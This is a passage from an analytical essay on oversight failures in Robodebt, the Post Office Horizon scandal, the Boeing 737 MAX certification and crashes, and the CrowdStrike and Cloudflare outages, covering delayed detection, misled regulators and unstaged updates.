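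In the weeks before Christmas 2016, DHS was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a legal magazine. The usually cited figure for the manual process is about 20,000 reviews a year, which suggests a roughly fiftyfold increase. The two figures may not count the same thing, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. At the manual rate, DHS would have needed more than 21 years to reach 433,000 people.

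The manual check had limited how many cases DHS pursued, as well as guarding against errors. When every case takes an official several hours, a department has a reason to drop the small or doubtful ones. Robodebt shifted that work to recipients, so DHS could pursue a weak claim with little more effort than a strong one.

### Five years of warnings

The first warning came before the scheme began. In late 2014 DHS described its idea to the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy. DSS's in-house lawyers replied that averaging might not comply with the law, which required officials to consider actual fortnightly income. Policy staff added that a debt calculated from averaged income might be wrong.

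Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes the commission's account of how officials dropped a legal warning about the scheme. In February 2015, DHS officials told two ministers that the scheme would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed their paper on 20 February. By 3 March, eleven days later, officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet which said that no new law was necessary. The proposal did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way of assessing income would stay the same.

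The proposal was part of a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. The commission described how pressure for savings was passed down through the management of both departments. It also found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed, a finding he rejected.

By the end of 2016, the scheme faced heavy public criticism. The commission thought that the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty became apparent" at the beginning of 2017, and that the government should then have abandoned it or revised it drastically. Instead, the commission found, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, used information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Tudge rejected this finding.

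From 2017, some recipients challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which ruled in numerous cases that averaging could not establish a debt. But the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions on welfare cases, and each decision applied only to that case. An appeal by DHS would have required the tribunal's second level to decide the question in public. DHS accepted the rulings without appealing and kept using averaging for other recipients.

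The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, began an inquiry in early 2017. The Ombudsman recommended clearer letters and better support for recipients but did not call averaging unlawful, and the government cited the resulting report to defend the scheme. According to Beach, the commission found that the report resulted from deception involving DSS. An investigator who depends on a department for its documents can easily miss what the department leaves out. The report also did some harm, because anyone who doubted the scheme could now assume that an independent body had checked it.

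Court cases ended the scheme. Early in 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and DHS recalculated it and withdrew the claim before a judge could rule. A second recipient, Deanna Amato, sued. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone, and on 27 November it consented to court orders declaring Amato's debt invalid. In May 2020 it promised to refund $721 million.

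People who could have acted on Robodebt knew enough to do so long before they did. The time to detect the problem depends on whose recognition of it counts. If the DSS lawyers of 2014 count, detection took no time, and stopping the scheme took all 52 months that it ran. If we use the commission's date of early 2017, detection took about 18 months and stopping the scheme took nearly three more years.

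If the scheme recovered money at a constant rate, it collected about $500 million of the $751 million total during the delay after early 2017. The true share is probably higher, because the online version had been running for only a few months by then.

### Why a common error took so long to stop

Robodebt claimed about $770 a minute on average, while Knight Capital lost about US$10 million a minute. Knight's losses built up in one account, where the people who would have to bear them could see them, while Robodebt's were spread over hundreds of thousands of people. The average claim was about $4,070, and the average recovery was about $1,970. Few people can afford to hire a lawyer to dispute about $2,000, and many of those affected were poor.

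Each recipient saw only their own letter and could not compare it with others, and many must have wondered whether they had made a mistake several years earlier. Some paid because disputing the debt was harder. The system treated a failure to reply as grounds for a debt, so the people least able to defend themselves appeared in the records as confirmed debtors. FirstEnergy's operators made a similar mistake in 2003 when they took the absence of alarms to mean that the power lines were fine.

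When a person won at the tribunal or produced the right payslips, DHS corrected that debt and the complaint ended, but DHS never changed the formula in response. These individual corrections also removed the strongest test cases one at a time, as nearly happened with Masterton's.

The government also judged the scheme by its savings, and false debts counted towards these just as real ones did, so a higher error rate could look like a better result. Once the expected savings were in the budget, anyone who wanted to stop the scheme had to explain how to replace them. Collingridge's theory predicts this kind of resistance to change, although here it came from the government, with no private industry involved.

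A single victim would have struggled to see how widespread the errors were, but DHS could examine all the cases together. It could have picked 100 averaged debts at random and checked them against employers' records. Even if only 5% of all the debts had been wrong, the chance of finding no errors in that sample would have been 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A small audit would therefore have been enough to reveal the problem to someone with the power to suspend the scheme.

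Such an audit only works if the organisation wants to know the answer. Much of Robodebt's history fits Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, in that officials stopped mentioning a known legal problem and so made it tolerable. But Vaughan's account does not require bad faith, which Australia's anti-corruption commission has since found in Robodebt.

### Settlements, findings and proposed rules

Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) investigated six people referred by the royal commission and found in March that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to independent MP Kate Chaney's statement *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), the NACC found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, intentionally misled DSS officials while they were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015. It also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy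 secretary at DSS, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison, and referred nobody for criminal charges, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

The two findings relate to the points where an outside check was most likely to work. Cabinet could have refused the scheme in 2015, and the Ombudsman could have exposed it in 2017. Leveson's theory concerns whether feedback reaches a controller. Feedback is usually missing because of neglect or poor design, but here individuals falsified it, and adding more overseers who rely on the same officials would not prevent that.

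The class action shows how much depended on access to documents. In 2021 Justice Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that "a stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. He approved a settlement of about $112 million. After the royal commission published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen, two claimants sought to reopen the case, arguing that particular officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

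In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation. Attorney-General Rowland said in her announcement, *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, that this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. Justice Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. Because the case settled, no court has decided whether officials deliberately or recklessly abused their powers, though Beach thought the evidence for this was stronger from 2017 onwards.

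Eligible people can choose a fixed payment, which is $1,750 if the government took money from them and $1,000 if it did not, or ask for an individual assessment, which can lead to a payment of up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness. A new category covers people who became ill after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them. The last payments are currently expected in July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

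New rules have come more slowly than compensation. The royal commission recommended that the government "consider" a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The framework would give people a clear route to review, require departments to explain in plain language how the system worked, and let outside experts examine its rules. The commission also suggested a body to audit such systems. Services Australia, the successor to DHS, says the government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. But in March 2026 Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions.

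A 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act introduced a narrower requirement. From December 2026, more than eleven years after Robodebt began, organisations that use computer programs to make significant decisions about people must disclose this in their privacy policies. This requirement would probably have done little to stop Robodebt, since people already knew that the letters came from a computer. Publishing the formula would have helped far more, because any welfare lawyer could have recognised income averaging and compared it with the statute.

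Robodebt broke existing law, so making new rules faster would not have prevented it. The commission recommended attaching legal advice to Cabinet proposals, publishing important first-level tribunal decisions, and putting officials under a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman. Each of these measures would make it harder for a department to keep a warning to itself, so they address the failure better than a new code for automation would. They still depend on officials complying, and a person willing to mislead an investigator may also ignore a duty to help one.

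### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The Australian government ignored the tribunal when it rejected Robodebt's calculations. In Britain, judges and juries accepted the figures produced by Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office from 1999, and sent people to prison. Horizon's faults made money appear to be missing from branches run by subpostmasters, who are self-employed managers. Between 1999 and 2015, about 1,000 of them were wrongly prosecuted and convicted.

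The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports on the first volume of the public inquiry's findings, published in July 2025. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, found that Post Office managers should have known the system was faulty but maintained that it was accurate. At least 59 people contemplated suicide, and he saw a "real possibility" that 13 people killed themselves because of what had happened to them.

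By July 2026, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry had published only the first volume of its report, which covers the human impact and compensation. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gives September as the earliest date for the rest, including the detailed account of who knew what. Police are waiting for the rest before they recommend charges.

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on computer records had to show that the machine had been operating properly. Parliament repealed that requirement because it was cumbersome and seemed unnecessary for ordinary equipment. The courts then applied an older presumption that mechanical instruments work properly. A subpostmaster therefore had to cast doubt on Horizon first, while Fujitsu and the Post Office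 held the error records.

Most computers work most of the time, which makes the presumption sound reasonable, but a court sees only the cases where something has gone wrong. It needs to know how often an apparent shortfall is false, and the computer's general reliability is a poor guide to that. Suppose that 10,000 branches balance their accounts every week and that the software reports a false shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. It is right 99.99% of the time, yet it produces 52 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest staff cause another 52, half the people under suspicion are innocent.

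Like Robodebt's victims, each subpostmaster faced the accusation alone, and the Post Office told many of them that nobody else had reported a problem. AECL had told hospitals much the same about the Therac-25. The subpostmasters succeeded by suing as a group. In December 2019, less than three weeks after the Amato orders in Australia, the English High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls.

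The scandal may also have had a precursor in Capture, a program some branches used between 1992 and 2000. According to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, a consultancy found in 2024 that Capture too was probably faulty. In October 2026 the government announced an independent investigation into the software used before Horizon. By the end of September the government had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 people under the Horizon compensation schemes, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

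In 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed the remaining Horizon convictions as a group but did not change the presumption for anyone else. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on computer records in January 2025, more than five years after the High Court's judgment. Restoring the old requirement for every email and parking ticket would be expensive and achieve little. A better compromise might be to apply a stricter test when the computer's output is the main evidence of wrongdoing, and to make whoever relies on that output disclose the system's known faults and error logs, since they hold the records.

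## Boeing 737 MAX: delegated certification and two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 more. On both flights a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

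The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the MAX's regulator, had handed much of its checking to Boeing, whereas in Robodebt officials misled the outside bodies that might have stopped the scheme. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its harsher judgements should therefore be read with some caution, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and test records.

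### How MCAS worked and grew

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the 737. Because the 737, a 1967 design, sat close to the ground, Boeing had to mount the engines higher and further forward. When the aircraft was flying nose-high, their thrust now tended to push the nose up further, which could lead to a stall, a sudden loss of lift. In one test manoeuvre the control column also went slack where FAA rules require a smooth feel.

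Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, which did not solve the problem, and then added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, if the angle of attack was too high. (The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.)

In the first design, MCAS acted only if both the angle of attack and the G-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing let MCAS act at lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the G-force condition, so a false reading from an angle-of-attack sensor was now enough to set MCAS off. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor stuck at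 a high reading, the following happened:

1. MCAS moved the nose down for up to ten seconds.
2. The pilot pressed a switch that stopped the movement and reversed it.
3. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again, because the sensor still showed a high angle.
4. The cycle continued until the crew cut the power to the stabiliser's motor with two other switches.

The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, and there was no limit on the total. Boeing had built a safer version for an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors and acted only once per activation, and the pilot could override it by pulling back on the stick.

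### The four-second assumption

Boeing did not rate a false activation as hazardous enough to need a second sensor, because it counted the pilots as the backup. It assumed the pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already trained for, and respond within four seconds. This matched FAA guidance, but an international panel of regulators that reviewed the certification found no studies to support the guidance.

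Boeing had evidence against the assumption from 2012, when two of its test pilots faced the fault in a simulator. One responded in about four seconds with help from a colleague, but the other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked whether Boeing should therefore design MCAS to a stricter standard. Boeing recorded the slow response in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but, according to the House committee, has found no record of telling the FAA.

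The redesign made slow responses more dangerous. If the stabiliser moved at a steady quarter of a degree per second, it would travel 1 degree in four seconds and 2.5 degrees in ten. Under the original limit, it would have stopped at 0.6 degrees, however long the pilot took to respond. Boeing had analysed single and combined failures before the change and decided that it did not need to repeat the analysis.

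Besides a moving stabiliser, real crews had to deal with airspeed and altitude displays disturbed by the failed sensor. The sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would respond to all of this at once. A separate alert should have warned pilots that the two sensors disagreed, but a software error had disabled it on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing had known about the error since August 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020.

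The day before the Lion Air aircraft crashed, MCAS pushed its nose down on the first flight after a mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next crew had no way of knowing what had worked. MCAS activated more than 20 times before that crew lost control.

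Euronews (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators blamed design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, and listed nine contributing factors in all. According to Molloy's summary in *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), they concluded that Boeing was the catalyst for a disaster that would not have happened without the other factors. That conclusion is fair to Boeing, but sensors fail and log entries are incomplete on ordinary flights too, and an airliner has to tolerate both.

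### Boeing employees as the regulator's inspectors

Under delegated oversight, the regulated organisation does part of the regulator's checking. The FAA authorises certain Boeing employees to approve work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than an outside inspector could, much as AI developers know the models they test, but they depend on Boeing for pay and promotion. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

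The FAA initially retained the authority to approve two safety analyses covering MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated the approval of that analysis to Boeing. In January 2017 it returned the other for corrections and delegated the approval of the corrected version. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

Some of the authorised employees raised relevant concerns about MCAS. In December 2015 one asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. When a similar question came up in June 2016, an engineer wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately if the reading was faulty. The employees did not pass these concerns to the FAA, and no rule required them to.

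Boeing also had a commercial reason to say little about MCAS. A main goal for the MAX was to let pilots of the older 737 switch to it without simulator training, which would have cost Boeing's customers money. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would have a "greater certification and training impact". The House committee found the reasoning in Boeing's database: "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". The staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, and an authorised employee approved the plan.

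On the morning of 30 March 2016, the MAX's senior managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. At 11:16 am, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not determine whether the pilot knew about it either. In 2022 a jury acquitted him of fraud.

Boeing says it told the FAA about the wider operating range many times and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. This may well be true, but Boeing did not update the certification plans to cover the low-speed function, and its table of possible failures still gave the old limits. The international panel found that disconnected groups within the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, so it was hard for anyone to recognise what the system could do. In Leveson's terms, the FAA's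 picture of the system was out of date.

After the first crash, Boeing concluded that it had broken no FAA rule, and FAA staff reached the same conclusion in a draft review they never finished. If they were right, preventing a repeat required new rules, whereas Robodebt had broken existing law.

### The 132 days between the crashes

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 6–7 November 2018 | Boeing issues a bulletin and the FAA an emergency directive; neither mentions MCAS |
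| 10 November | Boeing describes MCAS to airlines, and most MAX pilots learn for the first time that it exists |
| 27 November | Boeing tells the American Airlines pilots' union that a software fix may take about six weeks |
| 3–11 December | FAA staff estimate and review the risk of further crashes |
| January 2019 | The FAA begins its first detailed review of MCAS |
| 10 March | The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashes |
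| 13 March | The FAA grounds the MAX, after every other aviation authority |

The directive told crews to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser if they noticed the stabiliser moving by itself along with any of several other symptoms. The FAA had removed the name MCAS from the draft because it thought a term missing from their manuals could confuse pilots in an emergency.

Letting the MAX keep flying after the Lion Air crash was more defensible than it looks now. The FAA had acted within nine days, and pilots had used the procedure it recommended to save the same aircraft the day before it crashed. Boeing was already redesigning MCAS. The full investigation would take a year, and Lion Air had a poor safety record, so the FAA could not yet tell how much the design was to blame. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House committee that he had seen no serious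 warning signs in the discoveries about MCAS after the crash, because the cockpit's design relied on pilots to intervene.

The December estimate is the most damaging document in the case, but it also partly supports the decision. FAA staff calculated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX could have more than 15 further fatal crashes, with over 2,900 deaths, even with the directive in force. The estimate covered 30 years and an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, which works out at about one crash for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019. Even at its March size of 387 aircraft throughout, the fleet would have flown only about 250 aircraft-years between December and July. By the FAA's figures, the chance of another crash before the fix was therefore about 3%.

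That result depends on the assumption that only one crew in 100 would respond wrongly. The table shows how the estimate changes if more crews would respond wrongly and everything else stays the same.

| Crews that respond wrongly | Expected crashes before the fix | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 0.026 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.26 | 23% |
| 1 in 2 | 1.3 | 73% |

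The little evidence that existed supported the figures at the bottom of the table. One of the two test pilots in 2012 had responded too slowly, and one of the two Lion Air crews had crashed. Four cases are too few to establish a rate, and the directive should have made crews more likely to respond correctly, but a failure rate of one in 100 still looks very optimistic. The FAA apparently did not know about the slow test pilot.

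The first crash was a reason to doubt the estimate. About 240 MAX aircraft were in service by then, 17 months after the type began flying, so the fleet had flown at most 340 aircraft-years. At the FAA's estimated rate, the chance of a crash in that time was below 4%. Crews had not yet received the directive, which explains some of the difference, but a regulator that sees such an unlikely event should at least consider whether its model is wrong.

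Dickson, who later became head of the FAA, testified that the agency had not known the root cause when it made the estimate. He afterwards wrote to the committee that by the time of the directive, the agency had already decided that MCAS needed a design change. The case for waiting also weakened over time. The six weeks Boeing had mentioned ended in early January without a fix. Meanwhile, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, increasing the fleet, and with it the expected harm per day, by more than 60%.

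Short of grounding the fleet, the FAA could have halted deliveries or required every MAX pilot to practise the failure in a simulator. In January 2019 Boeing was still proposing that pilots only read about MCAS. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the symptoms of an MCAS failure differed significantly from those of a runaway stabiliser, so a written list was a poor substitute for training.

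The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches. According to the preliminary investigation, they then could not move the stabiliser with the hand wheel and turned the electric power back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes Ethiopia's final report, which gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after false sensor readings.

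That finding remains in dispute. NTSB (2022) unusually published its own comments after Ethiopia left them out of the report, and NTSB (2023) said the investigators had paid too little attention to human performance. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, some people involved in the inquiry think the pilots' performance mattered even more than the design. If they are right, the decision to keep flying looks worse, because the FAA had relied on 99 crews in 100 responding correctly.

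The FAA recognised the problem nine days after the first crash but took another 126 days to ground the aircraft. The second crash happened three days before the grounding.

### The 2020 law and the door plug

Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once per false reading, and never moves the stabiliser so far that pilots cannot overcome it with the control column. These safeguards are close to those on the tanker. The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020 and now requires simulator training.

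Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, 26 months after the first crash. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour in a critical safety assessment before it can delegate the findings. The agency also approves the Boeing employees who act on its behalf, and can fine managers who interfere with those employees.

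These requirements address quite precisely what went wrong with MCAS. The law also set a deadline of December 2022 for certifying new airliners without a modern crew-alerting system, but when two further MAX models were going to miss it, Congress exempted them in return for smaller safety improvements.

The next serious failure was a manufacturing error. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The NTSB found that Boeing workers had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that secured it. It blamed Boeing's training and supervision of factory workers, and the FAA's ineffective oversight.

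A law about approving designs was very unlikely to prevent workers from leaving out bolts. But the House committee had described the wider problem of production pressure in 2020. Ed Pierson, a former manager at the MAX factory, told the committee that he had warned Boeing's leaders before both crashes that the pace of production was endangering safety. He knew of no factory fault that had contributed to either crash, which may be why reform concentrated on certification.

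The FAA responded much faster this time. The next day, before anyone knew why the panel had come off, it grounded 171 aircraft with the same type of panel. Later that month, it stopped Boeing from increasing MAX production. The grounding was an easier decision than in 2018 because the FAA could inspect these aircraft one by one and return them to service within weeks.

Pressure on the employees who check Boeing's work has been harder to eliminate. The FAA opened a formal case about it in November 2018. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the new law found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced, but not removed, the opportunities for retaliation against these employees. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million, partly because a Boeing employee had pressed one of the checkers to sign off a MAX in time for delivery. The checker had decided that the aircraft did not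 meet the standards, so the safeguard worked to that extent.

The FAA has nevertheless kept the system, renewing Boeing's delegated authority for three years from June 2025. It had taken back the final approval of each new MAX in 2019 and of each new 787, a larger Boeing airliner, in 2022. Since late September 2025 it has let Boeing issue some of these approvals again, with Boeing's staff and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. If the FAA compares the results, it can see whether Boeing's staff miss faults that its own inspectors find.

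## CrowdStrike and Cloudflare: worldwide updates sent without staging, 2024–2025

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty file that crashed millions of its customers' Windows computers. The failure was still disrupting airlines, banks, media companies and healthcare days later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024). Cloudflare carries and protects the traffic of about 20% of websites, according to an industry estimate in IBTimes Australia's *Cloudflare Down* (2026). On 18 November 2025 it broke much of its own network with an oversized data file, and 17 days later it broke part of the network again by changing a setting.

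Both companies released new program code in stages but sent data files and settings everywhere almost at once, although a bad file could do as much damage as bad code. Unlike Boeing after the Lion Air crash, both withdrew their faulty updates within hours, so the main question is why the updates had already spread so far. The fullest accounts are the companies' own incident reports, which describe the software in detail but give much less information about who decided that some updates could skip the stages.

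### The twenty-first field

Malicious programs are often designed to hide from security software or disable it. Many security products therefore run partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and all other programs. Running there lets CrowdStrike's Falcon detect every program as it starts, block harmful files, and begin monitoring before most other software has loaded. But a fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer, whereas Windows can close an ordinary program that fails.

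According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new Falcon code went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Content files, which tell the code what suspicious behaviour to look for, had neither protection. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of them caused the crash:

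1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike released code to examine messages between programs. Its definition listed 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values.
2. The automated tests, the stress test and the first four content releases all used a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the program never had to look up the missing value.
3. On 19 July a new content file specified what the 21st value should be.
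4. A validation program compared the file with the definition, which also said 21, and passed it.
5. On customers' machines, Falcon tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. Nothing checked the length of the list, so it read memory beyond the end and crashed Windows.

The validator relied on the same wrong definition as the file, so it could not catch the mismatch. Microsoft's certification could not catch it either, because it tested each version of the code with the content files available at the time. If CrowdStrike had loaded the July file on one ordinary computer, that computer would probably have crashed almost immediately, since the next message between programs was enough to cause the crash.

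CrowdStrike says it released the file because it trusted the March stress test, the validator and the earlier successful releases. Those successes were evidence only about files with a wildcard in the last field. They gave false assurance, as the safe shuttle flights did before *Challenger*, although in CrowdStrike's case nobody had noticed the underlying fault.

Delaying the July file by an hour or two to release it in stages would have done customers very little harm, because the file was meant to gather data on *possible* new attack techniques. There is a real argument for skipping the stages when attackers change their methods quickly, since a customer who waits a day for an update is unprotected for that day.

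### Why the repair took days

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices, an average of about 109,000 a minute. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but CrowdStrike's customers included many large organisations that run critical services. Microsoft based the estimate on crash reports that customers had shared, and later admitted it was almost certainly too low, according to Vumetric's *Post-CrowdStrike, Microsoft to discourage use of kernel drivers by security tools* (2024).

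Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others kept crashing and restarting, so they could not reliably download a correction. Someone usually had to start each machine in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. If each repair took 15 minutes (an invented figure), 8.5 million machines would need more than 2 million hours of work, or a full working week for about 53,000 people.

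Microsoft (2024) assigned more than 5,000 support engineers and issued a recovery tool. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) states that more than 97% of Windows sensors (the company's term for its installed software) were online again by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was nearly complete by 29 July.

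Under the harm relation in the first section, harm ends when the harmful activity stops. That works for Knight Capital's trades, but the harm from CrowdStrike's update continued until someone repaired each machine. When a failure also prevents machines from receiving a fix, limiting how many machines receive the fault helps more than withdrawing it quickly. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of its customers' machines first and waited for them to report back, the file would have crashed roughly 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

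CrowdStrike corrected the field count, added the missing length check, and said that this exact failure could no longer happen. More broadly, it now releases content files in stages too, with a pause at each step, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. Staging reveals only faults that become active during the early stages, which is why it did not help Knight Capital, but the July file would have failed within the first stage.

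### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare's servers stand between websites and their visitors. They use a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a program. The model reads a file listing the "features", or traits, used to make that estimate. Every five minutes, a database query generated a new file, which went to the whole network.

Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the chief executive's account of the failure, traces it to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. After the change, the query returned duplicate entries. The file normally held about 60 features, and the software accepted up to 200, a limit that protected the servers' memory. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software stopped with an error instead of ignoring the file. (Prince also writes that the file doubled in size, which would not take 60 features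 past 200, so one of these figures must be imprecise.)

Cloudflare was introducing the permissions change gradually, one part of the database at a time, but this offered no protection because each file the query produced went to the whole network at once. The gradual rollout also made the fault harder to diagnose. Every five minutes the query produced a good or bad file, depending on which part of the database it ran on, so the whole network kept failing and recovering. Staff suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to fail as well.

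An automated test detected a problem three minutes after the first errors, and staff began investigating a minute later. They took more than two hours to become confident that the file was responsible. They stopped sending the file at 14:24 and had most traffic flowing again by 14:30. Cloudflare's access controls slowed the repair by keeping staff out of the tools they needed. The fault also disabled part of the login page, so customers who were not already logged in could not change their settings.

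### A second outage and a third

On the day of the first outage, Prince listed four improvements. Cloudflare would check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks customers' input, add more switches for turning features off worldwide, stop error reports from overloading its servers, and review how its software behaves when something fails. The list did not include staged rollout of configuration, though the company soon told hundreds of customers that it planned to keep single updates from causing widespread damage.

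It had not finished that work by 5 December. That morning, engineers were enlarging a memory buffer in stages to protect customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the new size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they turned it off with an emergency switch that took effect across the whole network within seconds.

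Engineers had used this kind of switch many times, and two weeks earlier Cloudflare had promised to build more of them, but no one had used one on a rule that called other rules. When engineers did so, an error unnoticed for years in the older version of the software broke websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Cloudflare (2025) admitted the same day that the unfinished changes would have helped to prevent the damage. The failure fits a pattern Perrow described, in which a safety device sets off an accident.

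On 19 December Cloudflare announced a programme to fix the wider problem. *Code Orange* (2025) states that the company released software first to employees and then to growing shares of customers, and reversed the release automatically if anything went wrong, while configuration changes could reach the whole network in seconds. The company conceded that such speed was "rarely necessary". It set a deadline of the end of March 2026 to stage configuration changes on all its production systems.

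The third outage came from the repair programme. Cloudflare was automating the removal of customers' own internet addresses from its network, a job that staff had done by hand. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the new program left out a value when it queried the database for addresses awaiting deletion. The database instead returned every customer's address blocks, and the program began deleting them.

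| | 18 November 2025 | 5 December 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How it spread | A new file every five minutes | Everywhere within seconds | About 22 address blocks a minute |
| Reach | Most core traffic | 28% of web traffic | 25% of customers' own address blocks |
| Until staff responded | 4 minutes | 3 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Until they stopped the cause | 2 hours 56 minutes | 24 minutes | 50 minutes |
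| Until full recovery | 5 hours 38 minutes | 25 minutes | 5 hours 7 minutes |

The times in the table start from the first harm in Cloudflare's timelines and differ slightly from the company's own totals. In February, staff responded more slowly than in the earlier outages, but the program deleted addresses one at a time, at 22 a minute. Deleting the remaining three-quarters would have taken nearly two and a half more hours, and engineers stopped the program well before then. The slow pace limited the damage even though Cloudflare had not yet brought this system under staged rollout.

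Cloudflare (2026) announced on 1 May, a month after the deadline, that the programme was complete. According to its *Code Orange* completion report, the company now releases internal configuration changes gradually "in most cases", with automatic monitoring and reversal. A server that receives a file it cannot read should keep using the previous one. More than 200 staff practised emergency access in April. Engineers must follow written coding rules, and an AI reviewer checks that they do.

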